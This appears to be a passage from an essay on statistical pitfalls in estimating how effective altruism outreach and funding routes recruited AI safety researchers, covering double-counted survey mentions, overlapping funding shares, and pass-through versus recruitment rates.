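It is easy to overcount people by adding survey rows. In the 2023 results, the rows for university groups, 80,000 Hours, effective altruism conferences and Yudkowsky contain 223 mentions, which would be 68% of the 329 respondents if each mention came from a different person. But each person could name four influences, so the mentions could come from as few as 82 people, or 25%. Some rows are also included in others. Bergal's table lists Redwood Research with nine mentions and, under it, its training camps with seven.

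Counting 80,000 Hours as a global health source can change the result even more, since adding its 66 mentions to Singer's 14 would raise the apparent global health share from 4% to as much as 24%. But 80,000 Hours had prioritized AI for years before the survey, and the row doesn't show how many of the 66 started with global health.

Good Ventures' money is easy to count twice. Technology fortunes supplied at least 80% of the philanthropic money in 2025, and an organisation that grew out of GiveWell allocated 72% of it. Those shares add up to at least 152% because most of the same dollars are counted in both. Researchers can be double-counted too. Anyone who counts a researcher's grant as a GiveWell contribution to funding, and then uses it to code the researcher as a global health recruit, is using one payment as evidence for two claims.

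The last error is to treat the share of researchers who passed through a route as the share it recruited. In the opening example, this turns 10% into 20%. If r is really 0.2, this error overstates the number of recruits fivefold, and a donor who relied on the larger figure would credit global health outreach with four people who would have come anyway for every one it recruited.
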